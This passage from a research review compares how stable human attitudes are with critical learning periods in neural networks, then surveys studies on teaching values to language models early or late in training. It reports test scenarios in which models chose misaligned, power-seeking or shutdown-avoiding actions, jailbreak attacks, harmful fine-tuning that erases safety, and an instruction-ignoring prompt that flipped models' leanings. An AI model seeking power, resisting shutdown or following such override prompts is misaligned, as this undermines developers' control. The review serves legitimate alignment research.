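Two 18-year-olds who start one point apart should be about .63 points apart four years later, while two 80-year-olds should be about .82 points apart. Ekstam also tested whether the increase in stability with age levelled off after early adulthood or reversed in old age, and found no reliable sign of either. A steady rise fits the increasing persistence hypothesis better than the impressionable years hypothesis. However, when Ekstam analysed the three panels separately, the link with age was statistically significant in only two. Over such a short period, differences between generations could also be mistaken for differences between ages.

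Ekstam interprets the result as a sign that people become less susceptible to change as they age. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure tracks only how the gaps between people change. Suppose that opponents of same-sex marriage start at .2 and supporters at .8, in equal numbers. Among the young, the opponents rise by .14 and the supporters do not change. Among the old, everyone rises by .07. The average rises by .07 in both age groups, but the gap shrinks from .6 to .46 among the young and stays at .6 among the old, so the old look perfectly stable on this measure.

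### Eight weeks of personality training

None of these studies exposed young and old people to the same amount of influence, but a training programme can come closer. SciTechDaily describes an experiment by Gabriela Küchler and colleagues, published in November 2025 as *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*. It included 165 people in two groups, a younger one mostly in their twenties and an older one aged 60 to 80. For eight weeks they attended weekly in-person sessions on coping with stress and handling difficult social situations.

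The researchers measured emotional stability and extraversion before, during and after the programme, using questionnaires and a computer-based test, and followed participants for up to a year. The two age groups improved by nearly the same amount. Cornelia Wrzus, who co-led the project, called this unexpected, since older people seem to find it harder to learn a new language or a musical instrument.

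The older participants spent slightly more time on the exercises, which may be why they changed as much as the young. Each hour of practice could have had less effect on them, so the extra time could have hidden a real difference in susceptibility. Even so, a seventy-year-old who is willing to practise can evidently make up for any such difference.

The sample was also too small to rule out a modest age difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between their average gains was roughly 0.3 standard deviations of those gains. The age differences in the telephone experiments on persuasion were smaller than that. The study had no one in middle age, the age at which people were hardest to persuade in those experiments. Everyone in it had volunteered to work on their personality, whereas few people volunteer to work on their politics.

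### Personality between 15 and 90

Personality also keeps changing for most of life without any training programme, and it changes more than people expect. In a 2026 study reported by Silicon Canals, Amanda Wright and four colleagues asked 887 American adults how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They then compared the answers with data on 166,971 people from eight long-running panels in Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and the United States.

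The panels measured five broad traits, known as the Big Five. From 15 to 90, the modelled averages changed as follows:

| Trait | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness to experience | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

These figures compare only the two ends of life, so a rise at one age cancels a fall at another. When the researchers added up the yearly changes regardless of direction, conscientiousness moved by 1.91 standard deviations, so it must have risen by about 1.2 and fallen by about 0.7. The respondents had placed the five traits among the characteristics they thought changed least. In nearly all of Wright and colleagues' comparisons of beliefs with data, people underestimated how much personality changes.

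These changes are large, but they are limited evidence about susceptibility, because the study tracked averages at each age and did not measure how people responded to any particular influence. The totals also start at age 15, so they include any change during the impressionable years. Wright and colleagues combined panels covering different parts of life rather than following the same people for 75 years, and their model has to make assumptions to separate ageing from differences between generations.

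A personality trait is a tendency to feel or behave in a certain way, which is different from a value. A woman can become calmer and more sociable at 70 without changing her mind about equality or obedience. Even openness to experience, a trait involving curiosity and a taste for novelty, is different from being easy to persuade. Küchler's experiment is good evidence that old age doesn't prevent deliberate change in general, but it doesn't show whether a similar course would alter what older people think is right.

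### Lasting change and changing approval

If approval sustains attitudes, as Newcomb thought it did among the Bennington graduates, adults should change their attitudes again when different ones win approval. Older Americans did follow national opinion in both directions. The Wilson Quarterly notes that they became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, as younger people did, and more liberal on most other subjects. Some may have changed only what they told interviewers, because their old answers had become embarrassing.

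Approval doesn't explain everything, though, since adults evidently accept some new standards and resist others. In *Struggles for Equality*, Bartels and Cramer (2011) returned to the high-school class of 1965, whose members were about 26 in 1973 and 50 in 1997. The share who preferred traditional roles for women fell from 22 to 6 per cent between those years. But their responses to the changed status of black Americans remained sharply divided, even though the civil rights movement had also transformed the country's laws and public standards on race.

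Some also had reasons for changing that might outlast the approval. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about a third of people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone who was gay. Kiley and Vaisey found that people's dispositions were generally settled but that changes in their views on gay rights lasted, which also suggests that these changes were more than a passing mood. But support for gay rights kept growing during their panel surveys, so people who had changed were under little pressure to change back.

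The protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 came closer to a test, because public anger later subsided. Keskintürk (2026) compared white Americans' attitudes to the police in several national surveys from 2016 to 2024. Young people turned strongly against the police, while older people changed less and their shifts faded sooner, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. However, nearly all of the change among the young came from Democrats, many of whom may have kept their new view because other Democrats still approved of it.

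## Critical learning periods in neural networks

In people, the effects of age are hard to separate from those of the job, friends and maturing brain that come with it. A neural network has none of these, so if its early training has effects that later training can't remove, learning itself must be able to cause them.

Researchers test for critical learning periods by disturbing a network's training for a while and then correcting it. A network has such a period if an early disturbance does damage that the correction doesn't fully repair. Most of these experiments concern vision and language, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

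### Blurring a network's first pictures

The idea of a critical learning period comes from biology. Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently damage its sight in that eye, and a child with a cataract may never see well through the affected eye if surgeons operate too late. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract in an artificial neural network.

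The researchers trained networks to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten kinds of object. They blurred pictures by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, which destroyed the fine detail. Each network started with blurred pictures and switched to sharp ones after a set number of epochs, or passes through the whole training set. It then trained for another 160 epochs, so every network got the same amount of training on sharp pictures, regardless of how long it had trained on blurred ones.

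If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp pictures.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different points in training. It did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it started much later.

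The kind of disturbance also mattered. When Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down or shuffled the labels, the networks recovered fully once this was corrected. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them. The researchers' explanation is that noise contains no information about real pictures, while blurred pictures train a network as if fine detail didn't exist. Sears expected young people to be open to changing their attitudes on any subject, but these networks had a critical period for only some kinds of disturbance.

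### Connections that strengthen and then weaken

To find out what was happening inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the output depended on each connection. Suppose someone changes one weight by a small amount *δ*. The effect on the network's predictions is roughly:

change in predictions ∝ *F* × *δ*²

*F* is the Fisher information of that weight. If *F* is 100, a change of 0.01 in the weight matters as much as a change of 0.1 in a weight whose *F* is 1. Deleting a weight with an *F* near zero would have almost no effect.

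The total over all the weights rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy continued to improve slightly. Achille and colleagues think the network first memorises a great deal and then discards what it doesn't need. The total closely tracked the network's sensitivity to blur, so the critical period coincided with the time when strong connections were forming.

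The blur also changed where the network held information. In a network trained on sharp pictures, the middle layers held most of it. When the blur lasted until epoch 100, the highest layers held more, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the sharp pictures returned. Networks that switched to sharp pictures earlier could still partly reorganise themselves. It is therefore plausible that the damage lasts because the role of each layer becomes fixed, but this evidence is only correlational, since the researchers did not test the idea by fixing or freeing the layers.

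### How a head start grows in a two-layer network

These image networks were complicated enough for the critical period to have many possible causes. For example, some of their units can get stuck at zero and stop learning. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, ruled out such causes by using networks with no non-linear parts, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each:

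output = *b* × *a* × input

Suppose the correct output equals the input, so that training should bring *b* × *a* to 1. The usual training method, gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to the effect that moving it has on the error. With suitable units, this gives:

- speed of *a* = *b* × (1 − *b* × *a*)
- speed of *b* = *a* × (1 − *b* × *a*)

The expression in brackets is the remaining error. Each layer's speed also depends on the size of the other layer, because a change in *a* hardly affects the output while *b* is tiny. If the two weights are equal, learning starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down again:

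| Size of *a* and *b* | Remaining error | Speed of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Adding a second route from input to output, like an animal's second eye, makes the output (*b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂) × input. If all four weights start at 0.1, the two routes grow at the same rate and each ends up producing half the output.

Suppose instead that the second route is blocked until both weights in the first reach 0.9. When the block ends, the first route supplies 0.81 of the output and the second 0.01, which leaves an error of 0.18. The first route's weights then grow at 0.9 × 0.18, or 0.162, and the second's at 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.018. The first route's weights are nine times as large and grow nine times as fast, so the ratio stays at nine to one. By the time the error reaches zero, the first route supplies nearly 99 per cent of the output.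 If the block comes after each route has learned its half, no error is left to correct and the block changes nothing.

The second layer greatly increases the effect of this head start. If each route had only one weight, both would grow at the same speed after the block, whatever their size. They would share the remaining 0.18 equally, and the second route would end up contributing 10 per cent of the total instead of about 1 per cent.

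Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated larger linear networks. When they blocked one route early, the other route learned everything. A block halfway through affected only what the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. The whole network still learned to give the same outputs in every case, so the block changed how it did the task without hurting its performance.

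To test whether early training can do lasting harm, Kleinman and colleagues gave networks a table of 10,000 numbers with only 2,000 filled in, and trained them to work out the rest. This is possible if a few underlying patterns generate the whole table, as a few basic tastes might explain most people's film ratings. Some networks first trained on a table with ten patterns, then on the final table, which had five. If the first stage lasted long enough, these networks were worse at filling the gaps in the final table than networks that had skipped it. This happened in networks with two or three layers, but a one-layer network filled the gaps equally badly with or without the earlier training.

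The harm occurred only when the first table was more complex than the final one, and it disappeared when the networks could see 3,000 or 4,000 of the numbers. With only 2,000, many different completions fit the known numbers, and early training influences which one the network reaches. With more, early training has much less influence, so a critical period in this model depends on how much the later data leave undecided.

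### Finding the end of the period

*One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect the end of a critical period during training, with the aim of saving computing time. Image networks often do better if they train on several altered copies of each picture, such as flipped or cropped versions, but training on three copies takes about three times as long. If the copies help only during the critical period, engineers can drop them afterwards.

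The team first searched by brute force, training 200 versions of one network for 200 epochs each and switching each version from three copies to one at a different epoch. Keeping the extra copies beyond epoch 24 brought little further gain.

They then looked for a signal that would reveal this point in a single run. The one they chose treats all the weights as one long list and measures how far its direction has turned since the start:

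distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the current and the starting weights

The distance is 0 at the start and 1 if the weights have turned through a right angle. It grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Fukase and colleagues take the critical period to end when the slope of the curve, measured over five epochs on scaled axes, falls below 45 degrees. In their test network, this also happened at epoch 24. Across five collections of images, dropping the extra copies at the point identified this way cut training time by 49 to 66 per cent. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.0.

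The 45-degree threshold is a rule of thumb from the team's early experiments. Their definition also differs from Achille's, because extra help may stop being useful before or after a disturbance stops doing harm.

They also found that late data can matter a great deal. After the critical period, they trained some networks on only 1 per cent of the pictures in each epoch. Restoring the full set for just the final epoch raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points on a collection with 100 kinds of object.

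### Catastrophic forgetting

A head start over a rival route does not by itself make a network resist new data. In the two-layer example, the product *b* × *a* changes at a speed of (*a*² + *b*²) × error. For the same error, the product changes 100 times as fast when both weights are 1 as when both are 0.1. So when the correct answer changes, a trained network of this kind moves away from the old answer much faster than it first learned it.

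Large networks also lose earlier learning when they train on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) defines it for language models as what happens when fine-tuning improves a model on the new data but makes it much worse at other tasks. The latest influence replaces the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what the impressionable years hypothesis would predict for a network.

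Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested which tendency is stronger when a model learns two languages. After about the start of adolescence, people find it harder to pick up a second language by immersion, and they rarely lose their first language if they stop hearing it. Younger children can lose theirs. A study the paper cites found that people born in Korea and adopted in France as children no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

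Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, each with about 130 million weights, tiny by current standards. They trained some models on English mixed with German or Finnish from the start, and others on six passes through the German or Finnish text before any English. Both groups received the same amount of English. If the models had a human-like critical period, those that started English later would have learned it less well, but their English was at least as good.

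The models also lost their first language once training on it stopped. Those that started with English lost it rapidly and eventually forgot almost all of it. Going through the first language 48 times instead of six did not prevent a large loss, but mixing some of it into the later training did.

The human pattern appeared only when the researchers protected the early weights artificially. They used elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving a weight away from its value at the end of first-language training. The penalty is heavier for weights with high Fisher information, the measure Achille and colleagues had used. Protected models kept much of their first language and learned English, their second, less well. A very strong penalty preserved the first language but almost prevented the models from learning English, while a weak one allowed the first language to fade.

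These results refute the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period for language. They are weaker evidence that the human critical period is innate, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, because people differ from these models in many other ways. The models also scored about 75 per cent on a test of English grammar on which people score 89 per cent, so one could argue that the models never properly learned a language.

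These results need not conflict with those on blurred pictures. Blur hid the fine detail that the later task required, whereas German and Finnish share useful structure with English. Even a first "language" of Java computer code helped models with English grammar more than most human languages did. The models also saw 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, which may have been enough to determine most of what they learned, as with the fuller tables in Kleinman's experiment. Early training might then have a lasting effect on how a network processes its input even if the network forgets what it learned then. No one has tested this explanation directly on both kinds of network.

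Some much older studies found that networks became less flexible as they were trained. One explanation is that the units in a new network give mid-range responses, which training can easily shift, but these responses later move towards the extremes and become harder to change. Constantinescu and colleagues note that those networks were extremely small, and suggest that modern ones have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem.

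### Settings that engineers choose

Engineers commonly make a network learn in smaller steps late in training. They do this by lowering the learning rate, a number that multiplies the push from the data at each step:

change in a weight = learning rate × push from the data

The learning rate for language models usually rises briefly at the start of pretraining and later falls to between 0 and 10 per cent of its maximum (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*). At 10 per cent, the same gradient changes a weight only a tenth as much as it would at the maximum.

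The learning rate schedule doesn't explain the critical period for blurred pictures, though. When Achille and colleagues repeated their experiment with a constant learning rate, the period lasted longer but did not disappear. Kleinman and colleagues also used constant rates.

The learning-rate schedule could, however, explain part of what Constantinescu and colleagues found. They lowered the rate while training on the first language, then raised it again for the second, as engineers normally do before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this may have made the models artificially easy to change. People do not become more adaptable again when they move to another country, so a fairer comparison might have kept the rate low.

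Resetting the rate doesn't undo everything the schedule did. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with and without the final fall in the learning rate, then fine-tuned them all and tried many learning rates for each. The table shows how the average test scores of the models with a constant rate compared with the best of the others:

| Size of model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
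| 1 billion weights | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The differences are small, but the order reversed at both sizes. Yano and colleagues attribute the reversal to sharpness, meaning how steeply a model's error rises when its weights move. A falling learning rate lets the weights settle into a narrow valley, where the error is low but rises sharply if they move slightly in the wrong direction. A constant rate leaves them in a wider valley, where fine-tuning can move them with less damage.

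Weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero during training, is another such setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested three strengths of weight decay at each of three learning rates in pretraining. At every learning rate, models with stronger weight decay did better after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

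### Why heavily pretrained models can be harder to fine-tune

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them all to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion copy before fine-tuning, but up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions afterwards. It also did worse on general tests, falling to about the level of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion. These results seem at first to support the expectation that long pretraining makes a model harder to change.

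The cause was greater sensitivity to changes in the weights, which is close to the opposite of stiffness. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models and found that it did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also destroyed more of what the heavily pretrained models had learned, and eventually this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Engineers can limit the damage by fine-tuning in smaller steps, but the model may then learn too little of the new task.

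A simplified two-layer network shows why more learning can make a model more fragile. Springer and colleagues proved that when the network learns one more feature of strength *σ*, its error after noise is added changes by at least (*n* − *σ*) × *σ*, where *n* depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. If *n* is 1, a feature of strength 3 can lower the error by up to 6, while a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The network learns strong features first, so longer training eventually adds only features weak enough to raise this error.

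It is unclear how general the problem is. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though it might appear with longer training. The same article also cites research on loss of plasticity, in which networks gradually become worse at learning new tasks. Most of that research used small networks or systems that learn by trial and error.

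Researchers also disagree about how much of the fragility comes from learning itself and how much from the learning-rate schedule that engineers choose. Rofin and colleagues attribute it to the falling learning rate, which makes models sharper. In Springer's experiments on small models, every run ended with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain the results. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the experiments don't fully separate the two causes.

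The advantage of what a network learns first arises from learning itself, since it appears even in linear networks trained with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The tendency to forget also arises from learning, because training only on new data does nothing to preserve what the network learned from old data. Engineers can still strengthen or weaken both tendencies. This complicates comparisons between copies of a model trained on the same texts at different times, because the copy that gets the texts later may be learning in smaller steps.

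## Teaching values to language models early or late in training

The experiments on blurred pictures and second languages tested skills. Since 2025, several groups have run similar experiments on values, giving language models text meant to shape their values at different points in training. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Some groups recommend teaching values from the first token, while others find that the last few per cent of training is enough.

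Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. When does text about values have the largest immediate effect? When must a model be trained on it for the effect to survive later training? How much can later training override? A model could be easiest to change at the end of pretraining and still best retain what it learned earlier.

### The largest immediate effect

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training texts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents to the training data, such as invented news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and does what its developers would want.

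The test was a set of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions, but it would bring the AI more power or save it from being shut down. Before post-training, a model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on scenarios that the documents covered, compared with 9 per cent for a model that was also given the documents throughout its training. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the models had not simply memorised answers.

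Tice and colleagues then varied when the documents appeared:

| When the model read the documents | Amount | Share of the text at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens | about 1% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | about 1% |
| In a short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion tokens | 50% |

Before post-training, the documents changed the models' choices most when they were introduced late in training, even though those models were trained on less than a tenth as many of them as the models that started early. Documents about misbehaving AIs also had the largest effect when introduced late, but they shifted choices in the opposite direction.

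The documents were also far more concentrated in the extra stage, which may explain part of their effect. Concentration can't explain why using the documents only in midtraining had more effect than using them throughout training, because training throughout included the same midtraining documents plus five billion tokens of earlier ones. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They also could not afford to repeat their training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

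Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled the amount of data more strictly, though they taught their models about music instead of values. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then post-trained them on music texts. Each model was trained on the same music texts exactly once, but the share included in pretraining ranged from none to all. Immediately after post-training, the models trained on all the music texts during that stage predicted such texts best. On the first question, both studies found that recent material has the strongest effect.

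### What survives later training

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 200 million tokens of chemistry, which made the models forget some of the music. This changed the ranking, and models trained on part of the music during pretraining now predicted it better than models trained on it only afterwards. The best results came from using some of the music during pretraining and the rest afterwards.

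In another version of the experiment, every model trained on the music repeatedly in post-training until it stopped improving. All of them ended up about equally good at it, regardless of how much music their pretraining had included. After further training on the chemistry, the models with more music in pretraining had again forgotten less of it. The advantage also appeared with data for training models to follow instructions, and in models with a billion weights.

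Post-training also changed the ranking in Tice's experiment. This training used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model trained on them only in the extra stage. This fits Feng's result, but a two-point gap is weak evidence without repeated runs, and the better model had been trained on eleven times as many documents. For a developer, the more useful finding is probably that adding the documents late worked nearly as well with far less data.

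In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety material was added to the training text. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful passages with a warning tag. The researchers added it from the start, after 20 per cent of pretraining, after 60 per cent, or never. Until it was added, the models trained only on safe text.

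The best starting point depended on decoding, the way a model's predictions are turned into text. Under ordinary decoding, which draws each token from the ten most likely, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent complied least often with harmful requests, both before and after post-training. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety. After this, the models that started at 20 per cent did best.

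Under a second method, called SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best. SafeBeam drafts ten continuations at once and discards the half that the model rates most likely to lead to the warning tag, so its success depends on how well the model has learned the tag. A model trained with the tag from the beginning has had more training on it. But when attackers tailored a string of characters to each model to make it comply, the models that started later resisted better, even under SafeBeam.

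An earlier start also meant more safety material. The model that started immediately had it throughout all 600 billion tokens of training, while the one that started at 60 per cent had it for only the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues note that more material did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter as well. That seems right, although the experiment cannot separate the benefit of starting later from the benefit of a first phase with only safe text.

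### Values taught from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of teaching values early and late, because its early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens. The researchers used a language model to write comments on 51 million pretraining documents. Each comment judges the document in the first person against a constitution, a written set of principles for the assistant. The comments average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion, about half a per cent of the 500 billion pretraining tokens.

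One model with 3 billion weights met the comments throughout pretraining, and another met them only in midtraining. Both then learned from the same 300,000 example conversations, written in the same voice as the comments. The results varied by test:

| Test | Comments throughout, compared with midtraining only |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas about AI risk, which the training never targeted | 19 points better |
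| Hard questions about the constitution | 14 points better |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) | equal or slightly worse |

The models also differed in the values behind their choices. The model trained on the comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The midtraining model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the comments. Late teaching was therefore enough to make a model refuse tricky requests, but it barely changed the model's priorities.

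The advantage of starting early was much smaller in models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, at about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard questions. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with scale. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, especially because the number of weights and the amount of text changed together.

To test what would last, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model got worse on the value tests, but those that had seen the comments from the start of training still scored higher than the rest. All of them also became much easier to jailbreak, whenever the comments had been introduced. The success rate of one simple attack rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back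 to about 2 per cent, which did more for refusals than half a trillion tokens of early teaching.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested teaching a habit instead of a set of priorities. The researchers inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, so that the model would learn to check its own writing and stop when it became harmful. They compared two models with 1.7 billion weights. The first learned the habit in both pretraining and post-training, and the second only in post-training. Both kept it after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful answers soon erased it in the second model, but it lasted better in the first.

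This durability depended on two aids. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original examples into the fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these aids, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning and from 0 to about 21 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. The model trained at both stages also received far more training, so its advantage may come mostly from the amount of training rather than the timing.

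### Why early exposure could protect a lesson

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network, the type in which Kleinman and colleagues had found critical periods. The network can use three kinds of feature, or pattern in the data. Features of the first kind help with every task in the same way. Those of the second kind are also shared, but training on different tasks pushes them towards different numerical values. Those of the third kind are specialised and matter only for the material taught in post-training, such as music.

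Since each layer's speed depends on the other, a feature that stands at zero in both layers stays there. General text never activates the specialised features, and ordinary pretraining leaves them at zero. Mixing some music into pretraining gives them a push of

effective strength = share of music in the mix × strength of the feature in music

The model learns strong features first, as Springer's network does. If pretraining lasts long enough for it to learn features of strength 1, music needs to make up just over 3 per cent of the pretraining data for the model to learn a musical feature of strength 30. This is why a small amount of early exposure can make a lasting difference.

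The two networks then learn music differently in post-training. The one with early exposure can use its specialised features, while the other has none and can improve only by changing the shared features. Later training on chemistry changes the shared features but not the specialised ones, because chemistry texts never activate the specialised ones. Suppose both networks improve by 10 points on music, and the one with early exposure gains 6 of those points through its specialised features. If chemistry training then erases everything stored in the shared features, that network keeps 6 points and the other keeps none.

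Real networks start with small random weights, so they could still learn a feature missed in pretraining, though slowly. A more serious limit for values is that an early lesson is protected only if later training is unrelated to it. Training on chemistry doesn't affect what a model has learned about music, but fine-tuning on harmful answers, or on the opposite political opinions, would activate the features that hold the value. The theory gives a reason to expect early values to survive unrelated training, but no reason to expect them to survive training that directly opposes them. So it is unsurprising that Li's model failed under harmful fine-tuning once the two aids were gone.

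### Reversion toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that when someone fine-tunes an aligned model further, it tends to revert toward the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They attribute it to the difference in data size: pretraining uses much more text than alignment, so further fine-tuning disrupts what the model learned in alignment far more. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples, and argues that those furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted contribute most to the reversion.

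The effects of a model's earliest training seem to outlast those of later training, as in the impressionable years. But pretraining is both the first stage and by far the largest, so reversion toward it can't show whether order or size matters. The mathematical argument for reversion treats all the data as one pool and would give the same answer if alignment had come first. Constantinescu's bilingual models hint that size matters rather than order, since they forgot their first language when a large amount of text in a second followed it.

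One result from Tice and colleagues also does not fit the idea that models are simply pulled back toward what they learned in pretraining. A model that had read about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining was at first more misaligned than an ordinary model, but less misaligned after both had the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they introduced such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm could outlast post-training, unlike the harm from much longer exposure.

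### Example answers and preferences

In post-training, models usually learn from example answers before they learn from preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion weights through both steps. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, whether a country should stop immigration) and collected five answers to each question. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

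Training on example answers sets a model's stance quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and its share of neutral answers hardly rose. Each time, the model moved towards the most common stance in its data, as 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Both collections are usually used to teach models to follow instructions, so these opinions were a side effect.

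Bhatia and colleagues report that training on two popular sets of preferences then changed the models' values little. With one algorithm, however, supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points, more than Alpaca had added on immigration. Most shifts were smaller, because the better and worse answers in these sets differ mainly in style and so provide little signal for changing a model's values.

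Bhatia and colleagues therefore built preferences with a sharp contrast. For 9,453 prompts they generated one answer in favour of a position and one against, and marked one side as better throughout. When the data favoured supportive answers, the Llama model's support for immigration changed as follows:

| Algorithm | What holds the model back | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A penalty for moving away from the starting model | none |
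| DPO | A comparison with the starting model | +53 points |
| SIMPO | Training that fades once the better answer leads by a set margin | +15 points |

The values from the example answers survived PPO because a penalty limited how far the model could drift from them. The developer chooses the strength of this penalty, and the model drifted further when it was weaker. DPO could change values a great deal, but it was better at reinforcing them than at reversing them. When the data favoured opposition to immigration, which the model had rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way toward that position.

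These are small open models, but Bhatia and colleagues say that a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, found the same pattern for safety in Google's Gemini, a commercial model. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.

### Removing a preference the model already has

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave models political leanings and then tried to remove them. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. First they trained eleven copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on example answers, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The trained copies gave the Democratic answer on between 0 and 99 per cent of the questions where they gave either party's answer.

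After a second round of training on example answers, every copy came out evenly balanced when the new answers were roughly half Democratic and half Republican, whatever its starting point. With DPO, the copies kept more of their old leaning. Balanced data hardly moved them, and the extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle.

Some copies never reached the target when the training included GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers from the model and rewards the better ones. A likely reason is that the algorithm learns only from differences between the samples, and a model with a firm preference rarely produces any. For example, if a model gives the Democratic answer 99 per cent of the time and the algorithm draws eight samples, all eight will be Democratic in 92 per cent of cases, and the algorithm will learn nothing from them. If the model gives that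 answer 60 per cent of the time, all eight samples will agree in less than 2 per cent of cases.

Even when a leaning seemed to have gone, it left a trace. Liu and colleagues took models that now favoured the Democratic answers and tried to push them the other way. The table gives the share of their Democratic answers that flipped to Republican ones, depending on the leaning the models had started with:

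| Leaning after the first stage | After a prompt to ignore earlier instructions | After fine-tuning on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 37% |

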